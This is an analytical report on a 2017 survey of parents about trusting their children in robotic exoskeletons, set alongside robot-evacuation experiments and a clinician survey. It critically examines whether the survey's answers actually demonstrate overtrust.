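# Jason Borenstein's survey of parents on overtrust of pediatric healthcare robots

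## What is overtrust, and why did the authors ask parents about it?

In January 2017, three US researchers surveyed parents of children with movement disabilities about robotic exoskeletons, powered frames worn on the legs or arms to help people move. The researchers were Jason Borenstein, an ethicist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two roboticists, Alan Wagner of Pennsylvania State University and Ayanna Howard of Georgia Tech. *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots* (2018) reports that more than 62% of the 97 parents would typically or completely trust their child to handle a risky situation, such as climbing stairs, in an exoskeleton. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that parents may overtrust the technology, meaning that they may trust it more than its abilities justify and so accept risks for their child that they would otherwise refuse.

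### Defining overtrust

Research on overtrust began with autopilots and factory automation. The survey's authors start from a definition in *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review of how people come to rely on machines. Lee and See describe overtrust as "poor calibration in which trust exceeds system capabilities", where calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and what the system can do. A claim of overtrust therefore requires measuring both the person's trust and the machine's capabilities, because even a very confident user does not overtrust a machine that is as good as the user thinks.

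Trust is an attitude, and it does harm only when people act on it. Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance on automation when the system is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for anyone to understand the automation completely. Too much trust is likely to lead to misuse, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define as overreliance on automation. People may stop monitoring the machine or let it bias their decisions. The opposite failure is disuse, in which people reject a machine that could have helped them.

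Borenstein, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*, give examples of misuse. The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground in 1995 when its autopilot malfunctioned after 34 hours of continuous use, and research on automated aids in medicine found that providers who used them overlooked certain types of cancer. They think reliability contributes to the problem, because people who work with a dependable system tend to discount the possibility of failure. Some people also trust by default, before they have any information that would justify it.

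Borenstein and colleagues include physical risk in their definition of overtrust because a robot that moves among people, or that a person wears, can injure them. In a factory, overtrust may stop an assembly line, but the operator is rarely in danger. They say a person overtrusts a robot when they accept a risk because they believe the robot can do something it cannot, or when they accept too much risk because they expect the robot to reduce it. Their example of the first case is a parent who lets a child climb a jungle gym in an exoskeleton, expecting the device to protect the child from a fall when it has no such function. Their example of the second is patients who overexert themselves because they feel that the device has repaired or replaced an ability they had lost.

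The two cases are hard to separate, since the parent at the jungle gym also expects the device to reduce a risk. Perhaps the best way to distinguish them is by degree. In the first case the device lacks the function altogether, while in the second it helps, but less than the user supposes.

In a magazine column of September 2018, the same three authors defined overtrust differently. They wrote that a person who overtrusts a robot misunderstands the risk of an action by underestimating the loss that would follow if the robot failed, the chance that it will fail, or both. This definition fits the formal model of trust in Wagner (2018), *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon*, where risk depends on the probability of each outcome, the size of the possible loss and the person's aversion to risk. Suppose a mother knows that an exoskeleton often stumbles on stairs but wrongly thinks that a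 fall would only bruise her son. She overtrusts the device by the column's definition, but arguably not by Lee and See's older one, because she has an accurate picture of what it can do. Researchers using Lee and See's definition would therefore ask parents what they think the device can do, while those using the column's would ask how likely they think a fall is and how bad it would be.

### The evacuation experiment

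Before surveying parents, Wagner and Howard studied robots that guide people out of buildings in an emergency, at first in simulations. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) asked people recruited online to follow a virtual robot through an office to a meeting room. The robot either went straight there or took a roundabout route through another room. Then a fire alarm sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot, follow the exit signs or retrace their steps. The robot was followed by 71% of participants when it had taken the direct route, compared with 24% when it had taken the roundabout one.

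After one mistake, most participants no longer followed the robot, which is roughly how people with well-calibrated trust would behave. But if the robot simply displayed an apology or a promise during the emergency, participants followed it at about the same rate as a robot that had made no mistake. The message "This exit is closer" also worked, although the robot's exit was about as far away as the marked one.

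Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how the team then tried the same thing in a real building. Forty-two volunteers, most of them college students, followed a brightly colored robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. They did not know the purpose of the study, or that a hidden researcher was steering the robot. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. After the volunteers closed the conference room door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The volunteers came out to find the robot, now lit with red LEDs, pointing them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked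 doorway they had come in through.

Paul Robinette, Wagner, Howard and two graduate students reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, even though half had watched it perform poorly minutes earlier. The researchers had expected that half to ignore the robot, as most participants in the simulations had.

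The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller exploratory trials with different failures. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo (2016) reported that, of the six people in that trial, two squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit.

These extra trials explain a figure in the 2018 column, where the authors wrote that 95% of participants followed the robot or stood by it. That percentage covers all 42 volunteers, not just the 26 in the main experiment. According to Wagner, all 13 people whose robot had made no mistake followed it, and 27 of the 29 whose robot had failed either followed it or stood by it. That makes 40 of 42, or 95%. The other two are very probably the pair who left the dark-room trial by the emergency exit. Some of the 40 only stayed next to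 the robot, so fewer than 95% of participants followed it to an exit.

A later experiment by Wagner's group produced almost the same number. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, triggered a smoke alarm on unsuspecting subjects and had a robot offer to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. They tested 112 subjects across several conditions and reported that 95.28% followed the robot overall.

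People do follow robots in an emergency, but Wagner leaves open whether they do it out of trust. When the researchers asked participants whether they had trusted the robot, 81% replied that following it meant they had, which looks like an inference made afterward. Some dismissed the smoke as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled it but did not feel in immediate danger. Many never noticed the exit sign because they were looking almost entirely at the robot. In Wagner's model, a person trusts only if they could also choose not to, and someone who sees only one way out does not have that choice.

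Wagner also describes an experiment by other researchers in which a robot asked people to let it into a locked dormitory. Fifteen of them thought it might be carrying a bomb, and thirteen of those fifteen let it in anyway, which is hard to call trust. Together, the experiments are good evidence that people defer to robots, but much weaker evidence about what people believe robots can do.

A more recent experiment measures miscalibration more directly, because the robot's advice was random and the researchers therefore knew exactly how good it was. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) describes the experiment, in which participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw eight photographs of targets, each for less than a second and with a symbol for ally or enemy. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to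 decide from memory whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with their choice and let them change it.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, even though the researchers had warned them that its abilities were limited and its advice could be wrong. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices about 50%. A human-looking robot swayed them only slightly more than a box-shaped one. The researchers never told participants whether their choices were correct, so they could not learn from experience how poor the advice was and had only the warning to rely on.

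These adults were making hurried decisions in a situation they had never faced before. A parent deciding whether to let a child use the stairs in an exoskeleton has more time to decide and knows the child.

### Why parents

In Georgia Tech's 2016 announcement of the evacuation results, Robinette asked whether people would leave their babies with a robot that carried a sign saying "child-care robot". Borenstein and colleagues argued in their 2017 book chapter that if people follow a robot that has visibly malfunctioned, parents may also let a robot make judgments about their child's well-being.

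The authors thought that parents of disabled children had particular reasons to overtrust robots. Such parents may be too preoccupied to examine a device's limits, or too emotionally invested in the hope that it will help their child. They may choose a robot over an equally good or better treatment because they assume a robot must be superior. In another of the authors' examples, a robot coach leads a child through rehabilitation exercises, and the parents let the session continue despite signs of distress because they believe the robot is the better judge of when to stop. Parents who think this way may also pay less attention to how the treatment is going.

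All of this is plausible, but it was still conjecture in 2017. Borenstein and colleagues cite works on parents' preoccupation and emotional investment, but these are about stress and the burden of care in families affected by autism, intellectual disability or brain injury, not about robots. The survey was a first attempt to ask parents themselves about overtrust.

The setting mattered as much as the parents' state of mind. In a hospital, staff can require a parent to stay in the room or limit how long a robot runs. Nobody can enforce such rules at home, where a child in an exoskeleton may encounter stairs, uneven floors or rain, which the makers may never have tested the device in. When Borenstein and colleagues wrote their chapter, the Japanese company Cyberdyne was already renting out its HAL exoskeleton and promoting it for disabled children to use at home. The authors thought it impractical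 to expect parents to watch their child constantly, and noted that confining the devices to clinics would lose much of their benefit.

Children are unlikely to make up for a parent's lapse, because they have little experience with complex machines and a limited ability to reason about the dangers. Teenagers in particular may test a device's limits. A child's safety in an exoskeleton at home therefore depends largely on whether the parent has an accurate idea of what it can do.

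### What exoskeletons could do

Borenstein and colleagues wrote that the best exoskeletons in early 2017 gave limited help with slow walking under controlled conditions. These devices strap to the body, and their motors respond to the wearer's intended movements and add support. ReWalk was the first that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for personal use at home and elsewhere. It was also then the fastest, at 0.7 meters per second, about half of ordinary walking speed. Developers had only recently begun to build exoskeletons for small children and infants.

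The survey used stairs as its example of a risky situation, and the makers of the three most common commercial devices took different positions on them. ReWalk's maker said its technology was meant to let people climb and descend stairs, but did not offer the stair function in the United States. Ekso Bionics, whose Ekso GT had FDA clearance for gait therapy, warned that its devices were not for sports or stair climbing. Cyberdyne advertised help with walking, standing up and sitting down, and did not directly mention stairs. An American parent who read all three companies' material would have found no promise that any of these devices could take a child up stairs.

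American rules on exoskeletons and stairs loosened in March 2023, six years after the parents answered the survey. The FDA cleared ReWalk's personal exoskeleton for people with spinal cord injuries to use on stairs and curbs. The clearance applies only to that device and that kind of injury, not to exoskeletons for children with movement disabilities in general.

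## How was the survey run, and what did parents say?

In *A Case Study in Caregiver Overtrust of Pediatric Healthcare Robots*, Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2019) say they asked about exoskeletons because these were the existing robots most likely to enter homes as clinically validated rehabilitation devices.

The questionnaire had 25 questions and took about 10 minutes. Fourteen questions were multiple-choice, four were open-ended and seven asked about the parent's background. One extra item checked that the parent was paying attention. Before the launch, scholars from outside the project checked that a draft was readable and its questions were suitable. Parents could skip any question, and those with more than one child with a movement disability answered about the oldest.

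The questionnaire described a robotic exoskeleton as a wearable machine covering the arms or legs that can help with walking or other movements. It also linked to a picture on the website of Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, a pediatric hospital system. Judging by the picture's file name, the device was an Ekso, whose maker warned against climbing stairs in it. The one-sentence description mentioned no such limits, so parents had to rely on it, the picture and whatever they already knew.

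Borenstein and colleagues advertised the survey on Facebook pages for groups focused on assistive technology, special-education technology, and support for parents of children with special needs. They wanted respondents with experience of such children and such technology, because other people's answers would have been hypothetical. The survey ran online through Qualtrics and received enough responses in two days, 18 and 19 January 2017, though the researchers had expected this to take weeks. Of the 108 people who entered the survey, 97 met the criteria for inclusion, such as having at least one child.

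### Who answered

The 97 respondents were 72 men, 24 women and one person who did not state a gender. They were 21 to 56 years old, with an average age of about 36.5, and about 66% had a master's or other advanced degree. About 45% were white, 37% Hispanic or Latino and 14% black. Of the 94 who gave their home state, 43% lived in the West and 34% in the South.

The parents' children with movement disabilities were 1 to 22 years old, with an average age just under 9. Four were 18 or older, because the survey had no age limit. Three-quarters of the parents had prior exposure, meaning their child had already used a robotic exoskeleton. The researchers did not ask which device the child had used, where, or how often. They assumed the children had sessions weekly or biweekly at most, because access is expensive and the training is physically demanding.

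About 92% of respondents were very or somewhat comfortable with phones and computers, and 83% said they would be comfortable with an advanced technology they had never used, such as a robotic device. Oddly, 52% were "very comfortable" with unfamiliar technology, but only 27% were with phones and computers.

### What they answered

The table gives the results of the main multiple-choice questions, with the wording shortened. Parents could choose several answers to the questions about activities and places, so those rows show numbers of parents instead of percentages.

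| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How much would you trust your child to handle a risky situation, such as climbing stairs, in an exoskeleton? | Very concerned 4%; somewhat concerned 12%; some concern but would trust 22%; typically trust 53%; completely trust 9% |
| What would your child try to do in an exoskeleton? | Walk 83; run 59; climb 27; jump 16 |
| Where would you want your child to be able to use one in the future? | School 77; outdoors 57; home 48; hospital or other healthcare setting 45; other 2 |
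| How adventurous or cautious is your child compared with other children? | Much more adventurous 6%; somewhat more adventurous 30%; about the same 19%; somewhat more cautious 38%; much more cautious 7% |
| Who should get the first warning of a risky situation? | The responding parent 48%; the child 41%; the other parent or guardian 7%; another relative or friend 2%; a doctor or other healthcare provider 2% |
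| How should the device warn or protect the child? | Visual warning 34%; audio warning 32%; vibrate 14%; stop working 14%; slow down 6% |
| What is the best way to alert you? | Phone call or text 46%; sound from the robot 30%; visual warning from the robot 16%; through the healthcare provider 8% |
| How comfortable are you with phones and computers? | Very 27%; somewhat 65%; neutral 4%; somewhat uncomfortable 3%; very uncomfortable 0% |
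| How comfortable would you be with a new advanced technology, such as a robotic device? | Very 52%; somewhat 31%; neutral 8%; somewhat uncomfortable 7%; very uncomfortable 1% |
| How often have you interacted with robots, such as a robotic vacuum? | Daily 2%; many times 53%; a few times 30%; once or twice 11%; never 3% |

The survey's headline figure comes from the trust question, in the first row. About 60 parents gave one of the two most trusting answers. Another 22% chose the middle option, which combined some concern with trust in the child, so only 16% expressed concern alone.

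At least 59 of the 97 parents expected their child to try something more than walking. Of the 185 activities parents selected, 102 (55%) were running, climbing or jumping, which the researchers regarded as beyond an exoskeleton's design or as a significant risk to the child. The 55% is a share of selections, not parents, and a parent who ticked all four boxes contributed three of the 102.

School was the most popular place to use an exoskeleton, and a hospital or other healthcare setting was the least popular, apart from "other". One parent wanted their son to have the device whenever he was with his peers. Since the question was about the future, some parents may have been thinking of better devices than those on sale in 2017.

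The open questions asked parents what concerned them most about what their child might try to do in an exoskeleton, and about what might happen to the child. Most answers were short and general, usually about falling or getting hurt. A few were more specific. One parent feared that the device would give their daughter "false confidence" and that she would fall while running or climbing. Another doubted that their son, who had a cognitive delay, could judge what was safe. A third worried that the exoskeleton itself would injure a child who fell in it, and a fourth was not sure that their daughter would wear it, because of how it looked.

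Borenstein and colleagues did not ask parents whether they would leave their child alone with a robot. The closest question was probably the one about the best way to alert a parent. A call or text, which 46% wanted, works at any distance, whereas a parent has to be nearby to notice a sound or a light. But a parent in the next room might also want a text, and the question was based on the assumption that a parent might need alerting. Two other results are relevant to supervision: 41% wanted the device to warn the child before any adult, and 77 parents wanted their child to use an exoskeleton at school, where teachers would be present but parents usually would not. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that parents may need reminders not to leave a child unattended in an exoskeleton, but none of the answers establishes that these parents would do so.

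### How representative and reliable is the sample?

Borenstein and colleagues acknowledge most of the sample's weaknesses. Only people who saw the invitation during those two days could take part, and they had to be on Facebook or know someone there who forwarded it. The respondents were better educated than the average American adult, mostly male, comfortable with computers and experienced with robots. The researchers kept the sample small because this was a first study, though cerebral palsy alone affects about one in 323 American children. They add that parents may not behave as they predict, and that because the survey was anonymous, they could not fully prevent people from answering it more than once.

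The 62% figure describes 97 volunteers from Facebook groups, mostly highly educated fathers who like technology. Because they were not a random sample, nobody can calculate how far the figure is from the truth for parents in general. Even a random sample of 97 parents would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points in either direction.

Men outnumbered women three to one in the parent survey, which is surprising. Mothers usually outnumber fathers in research on the care of children with neurodevelopmental disorders, according to Sharma, McPhail and colleagues (2024) in *Navigating the challenges of imposter participants in online qualitative research*.

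It is also striking that a two-day survey on Facebook reached more than 70 parents whose children had worn an exoskeleton. Some exoskeletons were already in use, but it was not until August 2017, seven months after the survey, that the US National Institutes of Health announced the first robotic one designed specifically to treat crouch gait, a common walking problem in children with cerebral palsy. NIH's *Robotic Exoskeleton Could Be Right Step Forward for Kids with Cerebral Palsy* (2017) explains that the researchers tried it on seven participants aged 5 to 19. Borenstein and colleagues also suggest that the parents may have lacked the experience to estimate an exoskeleton's risks, which is hard to reconcile with the 75% figure unless most of the children had used one only briefly.

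A fast response, an unusual mix of people and rare experience can all be signs of fraud in online research. Sharma and colleagues encountered likely fraud when they advertised on a public Facebook page for families of Australian children with neurodevelopmental disorders, offering a voucher worth 50 Australian dollars for an interview or group discussion. Within 24 hours, 254 people replied. About 80% of those who completed a preliminary survey described themselves as male, and a similar share as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, a group that makes up 3.8% of Australia's population. The locations Qualtrics recorded did not match where people said they lived, and two interviewees had the same voice. The researchers concluded that all the applicants were likely imposters. When they advertised again through a newsletter and a closed Facebook page with screened members, they obtained two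 interviews, both with women.

Pozzar, Hammer and colleagues had a similar experience in the United States with a survey for ovarian cancer patients, described in *Threats of Bots and Other Bad Actors to Data Quality* (2020). They posted the link on Twitter and Facebook, offered a $15 gift card and received 271 completed surveys in under seven hours. They classified 94.5% of these as fraudulent and the rest as suspicious. Only 16% showed signs of automation, so most of the false answers probably came from people. Two other studies they cite, which also recruited through social media, had lower fraud rates, about 60% and 28%.

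There is no evidence that any of the answers in the parent survey were false. Sharma and colleagues stress that genuine participants may show one or more of the warning signs, and that only a combination of several should arouse suspicion. The parent survey has more than one, but each has an innocent explanation. The researchers attribute the speed to social media and well-established networks of parents, and a survey about robots may appeal more to fathers. Money seems to have been the motive in the Australian and American cases, but Borenstein and colleagues do not say whether they paid the parents.

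The open answers give mixed evidence about whether the respondents were real parents. The remarks about a son's cognitive delay and a daughter's dislike of the device's appearance sound like those of real parents. Another respondent, asked what might happen to the child, answered only "The Hidden Burden of Exoskeletons for the Disabled". The researchers took this as a reference to an article in *The Atlantic* arguing that exoskeletons may draw attention and money away from making cities accessible. Pozzar and colleagues would probably have marked the answer as suspicious, because their warning signs include irrelevant replies and text copied from a website. But they required three such signs before calling a response fraudulent, and a parent could well have read the article and agreed with it.

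The survey had few means of detecting false answers. An attention question catches people who do not read the questions, but not people who read them and lie. Borenstein and colleagues report no checks of respondents' locations, internet addresses or completion times. *A Social Media Intervention to Increase Caregiver Knowledge of Early Infant Communication*, which also used Qualtrics, screened respondents much more thoroughly. Its researchers removed responses with duplicate internet addresses, locations outside the United States or unintelligible answers. They then emailed respondents to ask whether they regularly cared for a child and how old the child was, and excluded anyone whose reply contradicted their survey answers.

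It would be unfair to hold a pilot study from January 2017 to that standard, since much of the research on this kind of fraud came later. The survey also predates AI agents that can answer surveys as coherently and plausibly as a person, such as the one Westwood (2025) built in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. Because of such agents, a few sensible open answers would be much weaker evidence of a real parent today.

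### Two later surveys of parents

Later researchers who recruited parents through clinics and charities found far less experience with robots. The MOTION project, which developed a leg exoskeleton for children with cerebral palsy, surveyed 45 parents in Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands between 2020 and 2022. Hatzidimitriadou, Apps and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Training Needs of Professionals and Parents in Bionic Rehabilitation*, report that about two-thirds of the parents had heard of exoskeletons, but only three had used any robotic assistive technology.

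The American parents may have understood the word "exoskeleton" more broadly. The definition in their questionnaire did not say that the machine had to be powered, so some may have counted a brace or a walking machine at a clinic. Even some healthcare professionals named devices that were not robotic when the MOTION team asked which robotic leg devices they knew. A broader reading could explain part of the gap between three in 45 and three in four, though the picture of an Ekso should have limited the confusion.

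Although they lacked experience, 69% of the MOTION parents felt fairly or very confident about using a new robotic device with their child. Only two had any concerns. One was concerned about the device's weight and how it attaches to the child, and the other about what would happen if it broke or made an error. In the American survey, most parents wrote about falls and injuries. The wording of the questions probably explains much of this difference, because the MOTION team asked whether parents had any concerns, while Borenstein and colleagues asked what their biggest concern was.

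About 84% of the MOTION parents thought training should cover the technology's benefits, how it works and how to use it effectively, and 78% wanted it to cover safe use. Most preferred to learn in person, and 89% favored individual sessions. One parent asked for a hotline in case of problems.

Molteni, Bentivoglio and colleagues (2026) describe an Italian survey in *Defining the user needs for an assistive pediatric hand exoskeleton*. They emailed parents of former patients at a single clinic and analyzed 43 responses collected over four months in 2024. About a quarter of the children (25.6%) had used a hand orthosis or exoskeleton, mostly molded plastic splints or supportive gloves. Neither this survey nor MOTION's gives the number of fathers who responded, so they do not show whether the American sample was unusual in that respect.

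The Italian parents most often chose dressing, personal hygiene and eating as the activities an exoskeleton should support, and gave lower priority to recreation and using technology. Like the American parents, they saw school as the main place for the device. They worried most about its weight, followed by skin irritation, pain and discomfort. Nearly half would consider one only if the national health system provided it.

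They also rated their trust in hand exoskeletons at 4.0 out of 5. That sounds similar to the American result, but the risks are very different. A child may fall if a leg exoskeleton fails on the stairs, whereas a hand exoskeleton failure may mean a dropped spoon.

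## Do the answers show overtrust?

Borenstein and colleagues inferred overtrust from several answers taken together, because people who overtrust a machine do not usually know it. The best exoskeletons of the time gave limited help with slow walking, but 102 of the 185 activities that parents selected (55%) were running, climbing or jumping. Only 45% of parents called their child more cautious than other children, but 62% would typically or completely trust the child to handle a risky situation while wearing the device. The researchers concluded that parents "seem to think the technology will protect their child from harm" even where it cannot fully do so.

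Borenstein and his co-authors wrote that overtrust "may be occurring" and that their findings "lend some credence" to the idea that parents show signs of it. Even this modest conclusion requires interpreting parents' answers about their child as answers about the robot.

### Trust in the child or in the machine?

The trust question was about the child. Parents chose between answers such as "completely trust my child", and none mentioned trusting the exoskeleton. Borenstein and colleagues concede this, but reply that the answers still indicate how parents view the actions of "the child/machine system", and that parents may accept greater risks when they consider the child and machine together than when they consider the child alone.

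The researchers are right that the answers partly reflect trust in the device. A mother who would completely trust her son on the stairs in an exoskeleton must be assuming that it will not make him fall, whether or not she has thought about it. But the researchers cannot show that parents accept greater risks with the device than without it, because they never asked how far parents would trust the child on the stairs without one. The survey covered any disability affecting movement, muscle control or balance, so some of the children may well have climbed stairs every day. A parent of such a child might trust the child completely without the device and only "typically" with it, and would still count toward the 62% despite being more wary with the device.

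The researchers also did not ask what parents thought the device could do. Suppose two fathers both say they would typically trust their daughters to handle the stairs. One believes the exoskeleton will catch his daughter if she slips. The other knows it won't, but he also knows she holds the rail and waits for him. Only the first father overtrusts the device, but their survey answers would be the same. A third parent might also give that answer because they trust their child to stay off the stairs.

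Another difficulty was that the answer options put concern and trust on a single scale. The two lowest options expressed concern, the two highest expressed trust, and the middle one combined them. A parent who was very worried about a fall but still trusted a careful child had to choose which feeling to report or settle for the middle option.

Borenstein and colleagues contrast the 62% of parents who would trust their child with the 45% who said their child was more cautious than others. This is weaker evidence than it seems that something besides the child's carefulness explains the trust, because a child does not have to be unusually cautious to be trusted on the stairs. Another 19% of parents said their child was about as cautious as other children, and adding them gives 64%, close to the 62% who would trust their child. The researchers do not report whether these were the same parents.

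The open answers also fit poorly with the idea that parents expected protection. Most parents' concerns were about safety, usually a fall or an injury, which would be surprising if they believed that the device prevents falls. This is weak evidence, though, because the researchers asked parents for their biggest concern, and people can usually name one.

### What do the activity answers add?

Parents who ticked "run" were predicting what their child would try to do, which they might not allow. If the parent who feared "false confidence" in their daughter ticked both running and climbing, both answers counted toward the 55%, even though that parent understood the danger well. A parent who expects a child to try running, and stays close for that reason, may understand the risks better than one who expects only walking.

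Borenstein and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same awareness. They write that most parents would trust their child in an exoskeleton even though they know the child may attempt risky activities. This argument depends on the same parents having given both answers, and the researchers did not publish how many did. It would be worrying if a parent expected a child to run in a device built for slow walking and was content to let it happen.

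Of the 97 parents, 60 gave one of the two most trusting answers and 59 expected their child to try running. At least 22 parents, less than a quarter of the sample, must therefore have done both, and as many as 59 could have. Most parents may have done both, but the published figures don't establish that.

It is also unclear how many of the 102 selections were for activities the device couldn't support. The leg exoskeletons then on sale didn't allow running or jumping, but some models might have allowed climbing, since ReWalk offered a stair function outside the United States. The questionnaire's definition also included machines worn on the arms, and a child wearing one of those might still be able to run. However, the linked picture showed a leg device, so most parents probably had that kind in mind.

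### Comparing parents with clinicians

Without a measure of what parents believed about the device, we can still judge their trust by comparing it with that of people who should know more. Borenstein, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Trust and pediatric exoskeletons*, using 78 clinicians who treat children with movement disabilities. They recruited the clinicians between October and December 2017 through Facebook groups, Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, and a professional academy for cerebral palsy and developmental medicine, and gave each a $20 gift card.

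The researchers scored the answers from 1 for "very concerned" to 5 for complete trust. The parents' average can be rebuilt from the percentages published in 2018:

(4 × 1 + 12 × 2 + 22 × 3 + 53 × 4 + 9 × 5) ÷ 100 = 3.51

The clinicians averaged 2.4. About 57% of them were somewhat or very concerned, compared with 16% of parents, and fewer than 8% of clinicians gave one of the two most trusting answers. The difference between the groups is far too large to be due to chance. The table breaks down the results by prior exposure, which for clinicians meant working with children who used an exoskeleton.

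| Group | Parents' average trust | Clinicians' average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| With prior exposure | 3.77 (72 people) | 2.5 (20 people) |
| Without prior exposure | 2.85 (24 people) | 2.33 (58 people) |

The two groups answered different questions. The researchers asked parents how much they would trust their own child to handle a risky situation, such as climbing stairs. They asked clinicians how much they trusted "a child" to use the device safely outside the clinic. Parents could think of one child they knew, while clinicians had to generalize about many and imagine them away from professional help, a condition the parents' question did not mention. Borenstein, Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that their question did not specify whether an adult would be supervising. But they label both groups' averages as trust in a child to handle risky situations outside the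 clinic, which combines the two questions into one that neither group was asked.

The wording probably explains some of the 1.1-point gap, though it is impossible to say how much. The groups also differed in other ways. About three-quarters of the parents were men and three-quarters of the clinicians were women, and the clinicians were on average 10 years older.

Even a real gap would show overtrust only if the clinicians trusted the robots about the right amount, and they may have been too wary. Only a quarter of them worked with children who used exoskeletons. In *Clinician Perspectives on Autonomy and Trust in Robots for Pediatric Interventions*, Helmi, Sloane and colleagues interviewed 11 other clinicians in 2022 about robots that play with children during therapy. The interviews suggest that wariness can be quite general. Only three of the clinicians had ever worked with a robot, and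 only five would trust one that a person controlled completely. One doubted the operator more than the machine, explaining that she might tell the robot "to do something dumb and then it would do it".

The clinicians in the 2017 survey did not always choose the safest option either. When asked how an exoskeleton should warn or protect a child in a risky situation, 36% wanted it to stop working, compared with 14% of parents. Borenstein and colleagues had noted in their article on the parents that a device could cause serious harm if it stopped while a child was climbing.

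The clinicians were about as likely as the parents to expect a child to try running in an exoskeleton (65% and 61%), but far more likely to expect climbing (62% and 28%) and jumping (46% and 16%). Leaving aside the answer "other", running, climbing and jumping made up about 66% of the activities the clinicians selected and 55% of those the parents selected. If such selections were a sign of overtrust, the clinicians would have overtrusted exoskeletons more than the parents did, although they were much more concerned about safety. People evidently can expect a child to take risks in an exoskeleton without believing that the device makes those risks acceptable.

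Borenstein, Mahajan and colleagues did ask clinicians directly about the machine. About 64% thought parents would trust an exoskeleton to keep their child safe, and 41% thought healthcare providers would. The first figure is close to the 62% in the parent survey, but it is the clinicians' guess about parents, and the researchers never asked parents the same question.

### Why did parents with experience trust more?

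Nearly all the evidence of high trust comes from parents whose children had used an exoskeleton, who averaged almost a point higher than the other parents. Parents and clinicians without prior exposure did not differ significantly, but there were only 24 such parents. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations puts the gap anywhere between zero and one point, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

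Parents with experience were more trusting than those without, which counts against the suggestion by Borenstein and colleagues that inexperience explains the parents' trust.

Experience with exoskeletons may have given these parents misplaced confidence. A child who uses an exoskeleton at a clinic usually walks on a flat floor with a therapist close by. A parent who has watched several such sessions go smoothly has good evidence about walking at the clinic but almost none about stairs at home. Borenstein and his coauthors had argued in 2017 that people discount the chance of failure when a robot has been reliable, and hope for the child's recovery could add to the effect.

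Experience may also have given parents good reason for their trust. Borenstein, Mahajan and colleagues suggest that these parents know their child's abilities and have watched the child use the device. A father who has seen his son stop whenever he feels unsteady has a reason to trust him that a clinician who has never met the boy lacks. A third possibility is that the trust came before the experience. Confident parents may be more likely to seek out an exoskeleton, and clinics may offer one first to children who can manage it.

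The clinicians' answers do not settle the matter. The gap between parents and clinicians is about half a point among people without prior exposure to exoskeletons and about 1.3 points among those with it. If experience simply taught people what exoskeletons can do, the gap should be smaller among those with exposure. The larger gap seems to favor misplaced confidence, but the parents may have been learning about one child and the clinicians about many. The figures for clinicians are also uncertain, because only 20 had prior exposure and the researchers mistakenly left "How often" at the start of what was meant to be a yes-or-no question about it.

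To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which device each child had used, whether the child had ever tried stairs in it, and what the parents thought would happen if the child slipped. Observing families would be even better, because parents may not do what they say. In the evacuation studies, people followed a faulty robot far more readily in a real building than in a simulation, so the survey could understate parents' trust as easily as overstate it.

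In the clinician study, the researchers also report that parents trusted their child more if they were comfortable with new technology and if they considered the child less adventurous. Both correlations are modest, at 0.28 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation, and the direction of the first is doubtful.

The doubt comes from the comparison of the two groups' comfort with technology. The article describes parents as more comfortable than clinicians with computers and less comfortable with new advanced technology, but the published percentages show the opposite in both cases. 27% of parents and 88% of clinicians were very comfortable with phones and computers, compared with 52% of parents and 30% of clinicians for new technology. The simplest explanation is that the researchers scored "very comfortable" as 1 and later read high scores as high comfort. If they made the same mistake with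 the correlation, the more trusting parents were actually the less comfortable ones.

The correlation with adventurousness may be sound, but the researchers do not explain how they scored that question either. If they have the direction right, it supports the simplest reading of the trust question: parents who consider their child careful would trust that child more in a risky situation, whatever they think of the machine.

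### How the claim hardened

In a poster abstract about the same survey, Borenstein and colleagues were less cautious than in the 2018 article, writing that they "show that, indeed, such overtrust appears to be likely". The abstract lists a 2017 chapter by Robinette, Howard and Wagner as forthcoming, so Borenstein and colleagues probably wrote it before the article came out.

In 2020, Borenstein, Mahajan and colleagues made a new claim about the earlier survey, writing that it showed many parents would leave children to supervise themselves or keep watch from a distance through text alerts. The parent survey contained no question about supervision. The claim seems to be based on the 41% who wanted the device to warn the child first and the 46% who preferred to get a call or text themselves. But a parent standing at the foot of the stairs might well want the child warned first, because the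 child is the one who has to stop. About 17% of the clinicians also wanted the child warned first, and nobody has taken this to mean that they expect children to supervise themselves.

The caution was also missing when Howard presented the work to other roboticists. The abstract of her talk, in Robohub's *HRI 2020 Keynote* (2020), cites the parent survey to support the statement that a "propensity to overtrust becomes troubling" in high-risk activities such as healthcare. It says her studies, including some on children with disabilities, examined "this phenomenon of overtrust". The 2018 article had presented overtrust among parents as a possibility, but the abstract treats it as a known tendency and leaves only its consequences in question.

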